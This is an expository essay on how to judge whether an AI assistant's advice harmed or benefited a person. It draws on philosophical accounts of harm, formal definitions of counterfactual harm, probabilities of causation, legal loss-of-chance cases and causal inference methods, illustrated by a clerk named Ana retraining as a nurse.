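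Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, accepts that there is a harm to Robin but denies that Batman did it, because Batman is not responsible for it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, find this hard to make sense of. Someone who performs a kick kicks, and they think "harm" should work the same way. They also argue that Klocksiem has to treat Robin's not being happier as an event in its own right, which would imply that people suffer a harm whenever they miss out on anything.

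Feit keeps the account but holds that less follows, ethically, from calling something a harm. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. Unlike Feit, Bradley concludes from the same cases that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced with better-behaved concepts.

Matthew Hanser's event-based account does not compare the helped life with one that never happened. On this account, people benefit when they gain some of a basic good and suffer harm when they lose some, and preventing such a gain is a higher-level harm. Ana's new skills therefore benefit her whatever would have happened otherwise. But Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that an account of this kind cannot attribute a gain or loss to a particular cause. An evaluator would already know that Ana had gained something, and the account would not help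 determine whether the assistant contributed.

### Does the conversation settle the comparison?

Norcross thinks that no single baseline is correct. When we say that an act harmed someone, we mean that it left them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the topic of conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. In his example, his father's will leaves him half of an estate that he would have inherited in full without a will. In a conversation about his plans for investing the whole sum, it is true that the will harmed him, but in one about how badly he had treated his father and how little he deserved, it is true that the will benefited him.

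Eggleston finds it odd that we should need to know about a conversation, as well as the act and its effects, to tell whether "that was harmful" is true. People who use "harmful" don't think it works like "here" or "I", whose reference changes with the speaker. Norcross replies that people once thought the standards for "polite" and "sacrilegious" were the same everywhere, and few think so now. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, doubts that we can adequately specify the context or the appropriate alternative, and prefers to make the comparison explicit.

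Explicit comparison has a drawback, which Carlson takes from Bradley. Almost anything a person does is better than one alternative and worse than another, so everyone is always both harming and benefiting, and a rule against harm becomes impossible to obey. This is a serious problem for a moral code, but less so for an evaluator, who can say that the advice left Ana 18 units better off than her colleague's advice would have, and then defend using the colleague's advice as the comparison. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme (2024) partly explains how to defend such a choice. On his view, a situation raises questions about what would be good for a person, and only some of the possible acts are relevant to those questions.

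Recent critics doubt whether there is any fact about how someone's life would otherwise have gone. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, raise a related problem that arises if physical processes are a matter of chance. Fifteen years of Ana's life involve a great many chances. We can still ask whether the advice improved her prospects, but showing that it did would not show that it made her life better.

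### Harm and benefit as formulas

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into mathematics. Their definition assumes that each person would have had some particular result under a default action, even if we know only how likely each result was. The evaluator chooses the default, which serves as the baseline for Y(0). Then

harm = average of max(0, Y(0) − Y(1))

benefit = average of max(0, Y(1) − Y(0))

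where max(0, …) means that we count a difference only if it is above zero. Benefit minus harm equals the average effect, so two kinds of help with the same average effect may do very different amounts of harm.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Compared with no treatment, the results for 100 patients are:

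| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures 60%, otherwise does nothing | 80 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| Cures 80%, kills 20% | 80 | 40 | 10 | +30 |

The second treatment kills 20 people, but 10 of them would have died anyway. Doctors prefer the treatment that never kills. Two careers advisers could differ in the same way. Each might raise the number of clerks who qualify from 50 in 100 to 80, but one might also talk ten people out of courses they would have finished.

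Richens and colleagues make an AI system avoid such harm by subtracting λ times the harm from its score, where λ sets how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain. They compare this with ordinary risk aversion in an example about an assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a certain $10 through a trade, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant never makes the free $10 trade, however risk-averse it is, and may cancel the investment, because it treats every market swing as its own doing. A harm-averse assistant counts only the losses it adds to those Alice would have had anyway, and it never reduces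 her expected return.

They also prove a result relevant to training with ratings. It covers any score that depends only on the situation, what the system did and what happened. Under fairly mild conditions, for any such score there is some change in how actions lead to results after which a system that maximises the score may do needless harm, even if it retrains. Harm is needless if another action would have done less harm and been at least as good for the user on average. The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common, but it does mean that user feedback, which judges results, cannot rule out needless harm in every circumstance.

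### Making a difference and being a cause

These formulas alone still give the assistant no credit for Ana's enrolment if her friend was about to ring. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the mistake lies in the idea of causation that such formulas use. Their test for whether one thing caused another allows us to take away the supposed cause while holding some other facts as they actually were. In fact, the friend never recommended the course. If we hold that fixed and take away the assistant's advice, Ana stays at the office. So the advice caused her to enrol, although she would have enrolled without it.

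The test gives a different answer when two advisers speak to Ana on the same day. If we remove one conversation and hold the other fixed, Ana still enrolls. Neither conversation alone is a cause, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause.

| Case | Did the assistant make a difference? | Was it a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's friend was about to give the same advice | No | Yes |
| An adviser gave the same advice that day | No | Part of one |
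| The assistant left out a bursary she would have taken | Yes | Yes, since an omission can be a cause |

Some philosophers would ask only whether a cause made a difference to the outcome. *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* (Northcott, 2021) defends a simple theory on which causes are difference-makers, and argues that intuition goes against it in only some cases of pre-emption.

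Beckers and colleagues count an action as harmful only if its result falls below a default level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused that result rather than a better one. The default separates harm from failing to benefit. If Batman gives Robin no golf clubs, he does not harm him, because Robin had no reason to expect any. He would harm Robin if Robin were his caddie and had received a set every season. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where nobody tips.

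The two groups disagree about what the default should be. Richens and colleagues compare against a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them would count as doing no harm even if the patient had a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the evaluator can use "no treatment" as the default when asking what the drug did. They can also get the intuitive verdict in cases of pre-emption by counting only an action's direct effects and ignoring its effects on what other people do. Beckers and colleagues want a principled way to decide which effects to count, since an evaluator could otherwise choose whichever gave the desired answer.

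Richens and colleagues have a counterexample of their own. An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, that sniper would have held fire, but a second one would have shot the soldier. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not shoot, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death, and so as a harm, although no rescue could have succeeded. The freedom to hold facts fixed gives the right answer about Ana's friend but the wrong one here. Neither definition settles every case, and both leave the evaluator to choose the default.

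### Matching the baseline to the decision

An employer deciding whether to give its clerks an assistant needs to know what difference it would make, so the right baseline is whatever the clerks would do without it, including asking friends or using another assistant at home. If most of them have a well-informed friend, the assistant may cause many good decisions and still be a waste of money. Few studies use this baseline. Luettgau and colleagues compared a conversation about a personal problem with one about hobbies, but that comparison cannot show whether people would have done better to ask a friend.

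Two papers on harm come closer to the employer's question. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) compares a new medical treatment with the existing standard of care. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares experts helped by a computer with the same experts working alone, so the help can do harm only where an expert would have been right without it. The employer could ask how many clerks chose badly with the assistant but would have chosen well on their own.

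Someone choosing between two helpers should compare them directly. If the assistant leaves Ana at +30 and the careers adviser would leave her at +45, the adviser is better by 15. Measuring both against no advice gives the same gap, because a shared baseline cancels out. Giving each helper its own baseline can mislead, as Carlson shows with a game of darts. You win $1,000 for hitting one board, $1,200 for hitting the thin ring around it, and $100 for hitting another board. If you had not hit the $1,000 board, you would have hit the ring by luck. If you had not hit the $100 board, you would have missed everything. On the counterfactual account, hitting the $1,000 board harms you and hitting the $100 board benefits you, but you have no reason to aim for the $100 board.

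Carlson thinks this refutes the account. The alternative is to accept the result, as in the title of Feit's reply to Carlson and two colleagues, *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022). Whoever is right, nobody should choose a helper by how much each one's clients gained compared with what those same clients would otherwise have done. By that measure, an adviser whose clients had no other help could score higher than a better adviser whose clients had plenty.

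An employer choosing between helpers might also consider the harm rate, which *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the share of people who do worse under the option with the higher average. Accepting a slightly lower average for a much lower harm rate could be reasonable. But the harm rate depends on how the same person would have done with each helper, which is much harder to find out than the two averages.

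Praise and blame depend more on whether the helper was a cause and on what we were entitled to expect of it. The assistant deserves some credit for Ana's enrolment even though her friend was about to ring. The woman who pressed button 99 deserves none, even if she made the victim slightly better off. If a careers adviser doesn't mention that a course leads to no licence, Ana can complain of harm, because such warnings are part of the job. A neighbour who leaves out the same fact has only failed to help.

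The evaluator must also decide which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The manufacturer gave the car only those two options and says the car chose the better one. Bob says it could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. Beckers and colleagues' definition doesn't settle the argument, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about which options to consider. A company could similarly defend its assistant by saying that no better answer was possible with the information the assistant had. Ana could still blame the company if it could easily have given the assistant an up-to-date list of licensed courses.

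## Can anyone know what help did for one particular person?

Suppose Ana qualifies as a nurse, and an evaluator's baseline is that she got no advice at all. The assistant made the difference if she would have failed without any advice. But nobody can observe both her result with the advice, Y(1), and her result without it, Y(0).

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". One of his examples is a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can see her test score at the end of the year, but never the score she would have got with the standard programme.

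The problem seems to disappear when we flick a switch and a light comes on, because we are sure that the light would otherwise have stayed off. Holland points out that this confidence rests on two assumptions. One is temporal stability, which means that the room would respond the same way whenever we tried. The other is causal transience, which means that the first try does not affect the second. If the light had been flickering all evening, we would be much less sure that it would have stayed off.

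Doctors sometimes rely on the same assumptions to test a medicine on a single patient. They alternate the medicine and a placebo in random order over several weeks and compare the patient's symptoms. This can work when the pain keeps returning and the drug soon wears off, but not for Ana's decision to retrain. If she spent five years without the advice and then received it, she would be 35, with different savings and perhaps a child. If she received the advice first, she could not then forget what she had learned. Repeated trials might show whether an assistant's practice questions raise her weekly quiz scores, but not whether she would have enrolled without the advice.

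We could instead compare Ana with someone just like her who got no advice, as laboratory scientists compare two samples prepared so carefully that they treat them as identical. But a clerk of the same age and pay may be more or less determined than Ana, and nobody can prove that the two would have responded alike.

Another way to estimate the effect on Ana is to use the average effect from a trial, but this assumes that the help has the same effect on everyone. That is almost never true when the result is simply success or failure. One person's effect can only be +1 (the help turned failure into success), 0 or −1, so an average of 0.15 must combine people with different effects.

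### What a trial reveals about one person

Suppose a lottery decides which clerks get advice. By the end of the trial, 60% of the clerks who got advice and 45% of those who didn't have reached their goal. The advice made the difference for at least 15 clerks in every 100, and possibly for many more.

Each person belongs to one of four types. Out of every 100 people, let

- a be the number who succeed either way,
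- b the number who succeed only if helped,
- c the number who succeed only if not helped, and
- d the number who fail either way.

The lottery gives both groups about the same mix of types. Types a and b succeed in the helped group, and types a and c succeed in the unhelped group, so

a + b = 60

a + c = 45

It follows that b = 60 − a and c = 45 − a. Since all four numbers add up to 100, d = a − 5. None of them can be negative, so a must lie between 5 and 45. The two extremes are:

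| Out of 100 people | If a = 45 | If a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 45 | 5 |
| Succeed only if helped | 15 | 55 |
| Succeed only if not helped | 0 | 40 |
| Fail either way | 40 | 0 |

The share who succeed only if helped therefore lies between 15% and 55%, and the share who succeed only if not helped lies between 0% and 40%. Both columns produce the same trial results. A larger trial would measure the 60% and the 45% more precisely, but it would not show which column is closer to the truth.

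Now suppose that Ana was in the helped group and reached her goal. She is one of the 60 people of types a and b, and she needed the help only if she is type b. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first written in 2000, call the chance of this the probability of necessity:

probability of necessity = b / (a + b) = b / 60

This ranges from 15/60, or 25%, to 55/60, or about 92%. Tian and Pearl prove that the trial results alone cannot narrow such limits.

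If the help never prevents anyone from succeeding, c is 0, so a is 45, b is 15, and the answer is exactly 25%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It may be reasonable for a gift of money, but it is hard to defend for advice, because an assistant can talk someone out of a course she would have finished.

The trial is even less informative about the people who failed. For an unhelped clerk who failed, the chance that help would have brought success is b/55, which is anywhere from 27% to 100%. For a helped clerk who failed, like Ana's colleague Marco, the chance that the help caused the failure is c/40, which is anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the trial doesn't narrow it at all.

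### Data that would narrow the range

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show that it can help to add data on people who chose for themselves whether to get the help. Suppose that, among similar clerks outside the trial, half use the assistant. Of those who use it, 80% succeed, and of those who don't, 70% do. Out of every 100 clerks:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
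| Used the assistant | 40 | 10 |
| Went without it | 35 | 15 |

When people choose for themselves whether to get help, 75 in 100 succeed. The trial showed that only 60 in 100 would succeed if everyone got help, so at least 15 of the 75 succeeded because they went without it. Only 45 in 100 would succeed if nobody got help, so at least 30 of the 75 succeeded because they got it. The share who succeed only if helped now lies between 30% and 55%, and the share who succeed only if not helped between 15% and 40%.

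The answer for Ana changes more. If she chose to use the assistant and succeeded, she is one of 40 people, at least 30 of whom needed it, so the probability that she needed it is between 75% and 100%.

People choose partly based on things they know about themselves and researchers don't, so their choices contain information about who benefits. This confounding is useful here, although it usually makes researchers distrust data on people who chose for themselves.

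Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among those who chose the drug | 27% | 70% |
| Survival among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |
| Share whom the drug would save | 28% | 49% |
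| Share whom the drug would kill | 0% | 21% |

The men's result follows from the same reasoning as before. When men choose freely, 70% survive, but only 49% would survive if they all took the drug, so at least 21% survive by avoiding it. A woman whom the drug would save must survive with it and die without it, so she can't be among those who took it and died or those who avoided it and lived. That leaves at most about 28% of women whom the drug could save. The drug's average effect, which is the share of women it would save minus the share it would kill, is also about 28%, so it would kill none of them.

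The method can also test whether help ever prevents success. If it never does, the success rate among people who choose freely must lie between the two rates in the trial. In the clerks' case, the free-choice rate of 75% is above the higher trial rate of 60%, so the help must prevent some people from succeeding. A free-choice rate of 50% would have passed the test without proving that the help is harmless.

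All this assumes that the people outside the trial are like those in it, and that the help works equally well whether a person seeks it out or gets it through a lottery. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that medical researchers rarely rely on the second assumption, because taking part in a study creates hopes and fears that affect how patients respond. That assumption is even more doubtful for advice, since a clerk who sought advice may take it more seriously than one who got it in an experiment.

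Information about people's backgrounds can narrow the range too, as Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain. Suppose half of the clerks in the trial had savings. The overall results are still 60% and 45%, but the two halves differ:

| | Succeeded with help | Succeeded without help | Succeed only if helped | Chance that a helped success needed the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
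| Savings | 90% | 50% | 40–50% | 44–56% |
| No savings | 30% | 40% | 0–30% | 0–100% |
| All clerks | 60% | 45% | 20–40% | 33–67% |

If we don't know whether Ana had savings, her range shrinks from 25–92% to 33–67%. It shrinks further if we learn that she had some, but widens to 0–100% if we learn that she had none.

Researchers can also record the steps between the help and the result. For example, the advice might work only by getting people to enrol. Dawid and Musio report that trial data on such a step can lower the top of the range, even if nobody recorded the step for the person in question, but leave the bottom unchanged. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to narrow the range when researchers know only some of the causal relationships.

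### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued for more than 25 years that most statisticians should avoid such quantities. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check assumptions about it, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions. For example, the trial's 60% and 45% are consistent with the help having harmed nobody and with it having harmed 40 people in 100.

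He also thinks decisions don't require these quantities. He and Musio describe Juanita, a 55-year-old woman who is considering a cholesterol drug and worries that it might give her diabetes. She needs to forecast her chance of diabetes with the drug and without it. Similarly, if Ana knows that people like her succeed 60% of the time with the advice and 45% without it, she has a good reason to take it. She doesn't need to know how many of them would succeed only with the advice.

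Dawid and Musio accept that Juanita faces a different question if she takes the drug, develops diabetes, and wants to know whether the drug caused it. Forecasts are not enough to answer it, because she already knows what she took and what happened to her, and is unsure only whether the two are connected. Dawid and Musio agree that answering her requires counterfactuals, but warn that the answer will remain partly arbitrary. An evaluator who asks whether the assistant deserves credit for Ana's success faces the same problem.

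Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, answers Dawid in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000). Dawid's example is a person who asks, "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Pearl replies that the answer has testable consequences. If aspirin cured this headache, it is more likely than average to cure the same person's next one, so researchers could check by following people through many headaches. He adds that if an answer matters, it will affect some later decision, and we can see whether that decision was right.

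This works for headaches as long as the person does not change, which Pearl says we must assume. But Ana will face the decision to retrain at 30 only once. Tian and Pearl say the assumption is less justified in economic systems, where people's circumstances keep changing. Pearl's reply shows that some claims about individuals are testable, but Dawid's objection still applies to a choice someone makes only once.

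The dispute resumed over Mueller and Pearl's proposal to use these probabilities in medical decisions. Dawid and Stephen Senn, in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), called the approach "dangerously misguided". One of their objections is that following it could reduce the number of recoveries. In the drug example, a man who refuses the drug because of the 21% chance that it would kill him lowers his chance of survival from 49% to 21%.

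Mueller and Pearl call the risk a cause for concern but do not say that men should refuse the drug. Their best reply is that knowing about the risk could guide research. If doctors could identify the 21% of men the drug would kill and withhold it from them, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%. The average effect alone does not indicate that there are such men to look for. Likewise, a company might learn that at least 15% of clerks would succeed without its assistant but fail with it. It would then have a reason to identify them, even if the assistant helped clerks on average.

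Some people, like the doctors who prefer a treatment that never kills, think it is worse for a treatment to kill a patient than to fail to save one. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that such preferences can be coherent, and argues that statisticians should not tell people what to value.

But coherent preferences can still lead to odd choices. *The Application Matters* (2026) describes a player of Russian roulette who has a gun with six chambers, one of them loaded, and can swap it for a gun with seven, one of them loaded. Swapping lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. Suppose the results with the two guns are independent. The swap then saves the player if only the first gun would have killed them, which has a probability of 1/6 × 6/7, or 14.3%. It kills the player if only the second gun would have killed them, which has a probability of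 5/6 × 1/7, or 11.9%. Someone who counts a death caused by the swap as more than 1.2 times as bad as a death it fails to prevent will keep the more dangerous gun.

Such conflicts may be less common than the argument suggests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that judgments of harm based on counterfactuals and those based only on experiments will always agree, so people on both sides would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. An assistant choosing advice can therefore usually rely on averages for people like Ana. Dawid's objection is much less helpful to an evaluator who wants to credit the assistant with her success, because Dawid agrees that this kind of question requires counterfactuals.

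### Can people tell whether help worked for them?

Ana knows more about her own life than any researcher does, so it seems sensible to ask her whether she would have qualified without the assistant. Managers of job-training programmes often rely on participants' survey answers because they can't afford a proper trial, according to the publisher of *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, a 2021 book by the economists Jeffrey Smith, Alexander Whalley and Nathaniel Wilcox.

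The three economists tested such answers in an earlier paper, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2020), using the experimental evaluation of the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme. Researchers can use a trial like this to estimate how much the training did for different participants, then check whether those who gained more were also more likely to say it had helped them.

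Researchers found no relationship between participants' evaluations and the estimated effects. The evaluations were correlated with how much service people had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the programme, so people seem to judge help by what they can see.

Each of these can mislead. In the breakup trial, about three-quarters of the improvement would have happened without the chatbot. If everyone in the clerks' trial who got help and succeeded said that the help made the difference, the survey would show that it worked for 60% of those helped, whether the true figure was 15% or 55%. The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study who praised their counsellors thirty years later may also have credited them with things that would have happened anyway.

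The finding is a good reason not to treat "it changed my life" as a measurement of an effect. But people may still know something about what would have happened to them without the help. Estimates of how much different participants gained are imprecise, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, and these estimates can't show whether any one participant was right.

People are probably more reliable about facts that someone else could use to work out an answer. Ana can say whether she had heard of the course before the conversation, whether she had already asked for an application form, and who else was encouraging her. Asking her beforehand what she would do without advice would be better still. She might predict wrongly, but how well things later turned out could not influence her answer.

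### How courts decide anyway

Judges often have to decide whether one event caused another in a particular person's life, and they can't refuse just because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. In civil cases they usually ask whether the first event more likely than not caused the second, a standard lawyers call the balance of probabilities.

Courts have often applied this standard to statistics by asking whether an exposure at least doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl's limits show what this rule gets right. Without confounding, the probability of necessity is at least

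1 − 1 / (risk ratio)

where the risk ratio is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among the rest. If the ratio is above 2, the probability must be above 50%. In the clerks' trial the ratio is 60/45, or 1.33, which guarantees only 25%. The success rate without help would have to be below 30% to guarantee more than half. But Dawid and Musio point out that a ratio below 2 does not show that the probability is below 50%. In the clerks' trial it could be as high as 92%.

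Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit in which the rule fails badly. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. From these rates alone, we can conclude only that the drug had at least a 12.5% chance of being the cause when a user died. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Since non-users are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 in 1,000 patients overall, which accounts for everyone who would die without the drug. The users who died would therefore have survived without it, so the drug must have killed them all. The figures are contrived, and real cases are rarely so clear. More than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court examined two of the cases closely and found that neither woman had shown that the drug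 caused her diabetes.

English law has a more detailed method for cases of negligent legal advice, which resemble Ana's because the loss depends on what a person would have done with better advice. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to advise clients properly about a property deal, and the clients ended up without a warranty protecting them from a former tenant's liabilities. With better advice, the clients might have asked for one, and the other side might have agreed.

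Mondaq's *Supreme Court considers loss of chance in professional negligence claim* explains that the Court of Appeal treated these two uncertainties differently. Clients must prove on the balance of probabilities what they themselves would have done. If they succeed, the court treats it as certain that they would have done it. The court then estimates the chance that other people would have acted in the clients' favour, and awards that fraction of the clients' loss.

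Suppose a careers adviser negligently fails to tell Ana about a £10,000 bursary, and a court applies the same method. If there is a 51% chance that she would have applied and a 40% chance that the fund would then have accepted her, she gets 40% of £10,000, or £4,000. If the chance that she would have applied is only 49%, she gets nothing. The £4,000 is certain to be wrong in Ana's case, because she would have received either the whole bursary or none of it. Over many similar cases, though, multiplying the bursary by the chance of acceptance gives about the right total.

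The Supreme Court confirmed the method in *Perry v Raleys* (2019). Mr Perry was a retired miner with vibration white finger, which is caused by using vibrating tools and weakens the grip. Sufferers often need help with jobs such as gardening and DIY (Thomson, 2019, *Case Comment*). Mr Perry's solicitors had settled his compensation claim without properly advising him that he could also claim for this help, and he sued them for the lost opportunity.

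The trial judge examined whether Mr Perry would have made an honest claim, and decided against him. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and awarded him £14,556.15 plus interest, but the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's order. Lord Briggs held that the judge had been entitled to investigate the point. The law firm Wiggin notes that Mr Perry did not have to prove that his claim would have succeeded, only that he would have made it honestly. The court could hear evidence in the ordinary way about whether he could do his own gardening, because that was a fact about his past.

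An evaluator could borrow the court's approach. Suppose the assistant helped Ana write her college application and she got a place. The evaluator would first look for evidence of what she would have done alone. If she had never considered applying, the assistant gets credit for the place. If she had already filled in half the form, she would probably have applied anyway, and the evaluator has to estimate how the college would have responded. If colleges accept 60% of applications written with the assistant's help and 45% of those written without it, Ana would have had a 45% chance alone, so the evaluator might credit the assistant with the other 55% of the place.

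That 55% lies well inside the 25–92% range for the clerks' trial, which had the same success rates. But it depends on a further assumption, that Ana's success with help reveals nothing about how she would have done without it. Applicants who succeed with help are often strong enough to have succeeded alone. If Ana was one of the stronger applicants, the assistant deserves less than 55% of the credit, and an evaluator who knows her school grades should lower the figure.

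## How can one assistant's influence be separated from everything else?

To credit the assistant with part of Ana's college place, an evaluator needs to know how often similar applicants succeed without it. The easiest comparison is with people who never used it, but people who seek help differ from those who don't, a problem statisticians call self-selection. They may be more determined, which makes the assistant look more effective than it is, or they may ask because something has gone wrong, which makes it look less effective.

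### Does loneliness lead to chatbots, or do chatbots lead to loneliness?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Every four months, participants reported how emotionally isolated they felt and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. People who had increased their use also tended to feel more isolated by the next survey.

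A single survey would have found that chatbot users were lonelier, but not how much of the loneliness came before the chatbot use. Repeated surveys establish the order of events, but that still doesn't prove a cause. For example, a man whose closest friend is about to emigrate might start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier in July, after the friend has gone. The chatbot didn't cause the added loneliness, even though he started using it first, and it may even have made his friend's absence easier to bear.

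Chatbot use predicted later loneliness when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

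Experiments avoid the problem of who came to the chatbot and why. Fortune (2026) reports on one with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The conversations may have made the chatbot users lonelier. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and detected no significant effect of the kind assigned on loneliness or dependence. Both results can be right, because the French experiment compared chatting with not chatting, while Fang and colleagues compared ways of chatting.

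Self-selection can occur even inside a trial. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results. But as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so this does not show that heavier use caused the worse results.

### When earlier advice affects later use

Evaluators usually deal with confounding by comparing people who are alike in whatever might distort the result, such as savings. That method fails when someone uses the assistant repeatedly, as Ana does. She consults it more when her plan is going badly, and how the plan is going depends partly on the advice she got earlier.

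Suppose 400 students start a two-year nursing course, and half of them use an assistant in the first year for reasons unrelated to their prospects. By the end of that year, 80 of the 200 users are struggling, compared with 120 of the 200 non-users. In the second year, three-quarters of all struggling students use the assistant, but only a quarter of those on track do. Second-year use raises the chance of qualifying from 30% to 40% for a struggling student, and from 70% to 80% for one on track.

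| Share who qualify | Used it both years | Used it in neither | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 53% | 57% | −3 |
| Struggling students only | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| On-track students only | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| If everyone had done the same | 64% | 46% | +18 |

The first row makes the assistant look slightly harmful because the students who kept using it were mostly those who were struggling. Comparing struggling students with one another, and on-track students with one another, removes that distortion but gives an effect of only 10 points, because it misses the benefit to students whom first-year help kept from struggling. The real effect of using the assistant for both years is 18 points.

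*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives this as one of two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails. The other is that adjustment can end up comparing people whose hidden problems differ. A student who struggles despite a year of help may well have some other problem, such as an illness, that nobody recorded, while one who struggles without help may simply have needed it. Comparing these students means comparing helped people who have worse hidden problems with unhelped people who have milder ones, so the help can appear harmful even if it does nothing.

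### Robins's remedy

James Robins, an epidemiologist at Harvard, developed several methods for this situation. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) explains one in which researchers give each person a weight instead of comparing people in the same condition. They estimate how likely each person was, given their history so far, to get the help they actually got, and someone who had a one-in-four chance counts as four people.

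In the example, 90 students used the assistant in both years. The 30 who were on track had a one-in-four chance of using it in the second year, so they count as 120. The 60 who were struggling had a three-in-four chance, so they count as 80. Together they represent 200 students, with the same mix of struggling and on-track students as all the first-year users. Of these, 128 qualify, or 64%. The same procedure gives 46% for students who never used the assistant.

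The difference can be just as large in real data. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) analyzes data on 2,178 men with HIV, 1,296 of whom started taking the drug zidovudine. A low count of certain immune cells made men more likely both to start the drug and to die, and the drug also affected the count. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3, which still made the drug look dangerous. Weighting reduced it to 0.7, so the drug appeared to save lives.

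Weighting works only under some demanding assumptions:

- Researchers have recorded everything that affects both the use of help and the result. Robins and colleagues say that data cannot test this. An assistant's records might include every question Ana asked but not the week her mother fell ill.
- At every point, people with any given history have some chance of using the help and some chance of not using it. If every student who fails an exam consults the assistant, no one can stand in for a student who fails and doesn't.
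- Researchers have estimated those chances correctly. Errors matter most for unusual people, since someone with a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty.

Researchers can use similar weights to account for people who drop out of a study, if they have recorded the reasons people leave. But Ana cannot use this form of the method to find out whether advice helps more in a bad month than in a good one. Robins and colleagues recommend a different method for studying how the effect of help varies with a condition that changes over time.

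### Letting a lottery decide

If researchers can arrange a lottery, they don't have to record every reason for seeking help. They don't always need to control access to the whole assistant either:

| Design | What the lottery decides | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | Who can use the assistant | The average effect of having access, even for people who rarely use it |
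| Randomised encouragement | Who gets an invitation or reminder | The effect of the invitation and, with further assumptions, of use by people it persuaded |
| Hold-out group | Who goes without a new feature | The effect of that feature on people who have the rest of the assistant |
| Staggered release | Who gets the assistant first | The effect of having it during the months when others are still waiting |

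Researchers can randomise access by giving the assistant to newcomers or, as Zhao and colleagues did, by taking it away from regular users. The two approaches may produce different results because a newcomer still has the habits and contacts that a long-standing user may have lost. A trial on newcomers could therefore miss what three years of daily advice did to Ana.

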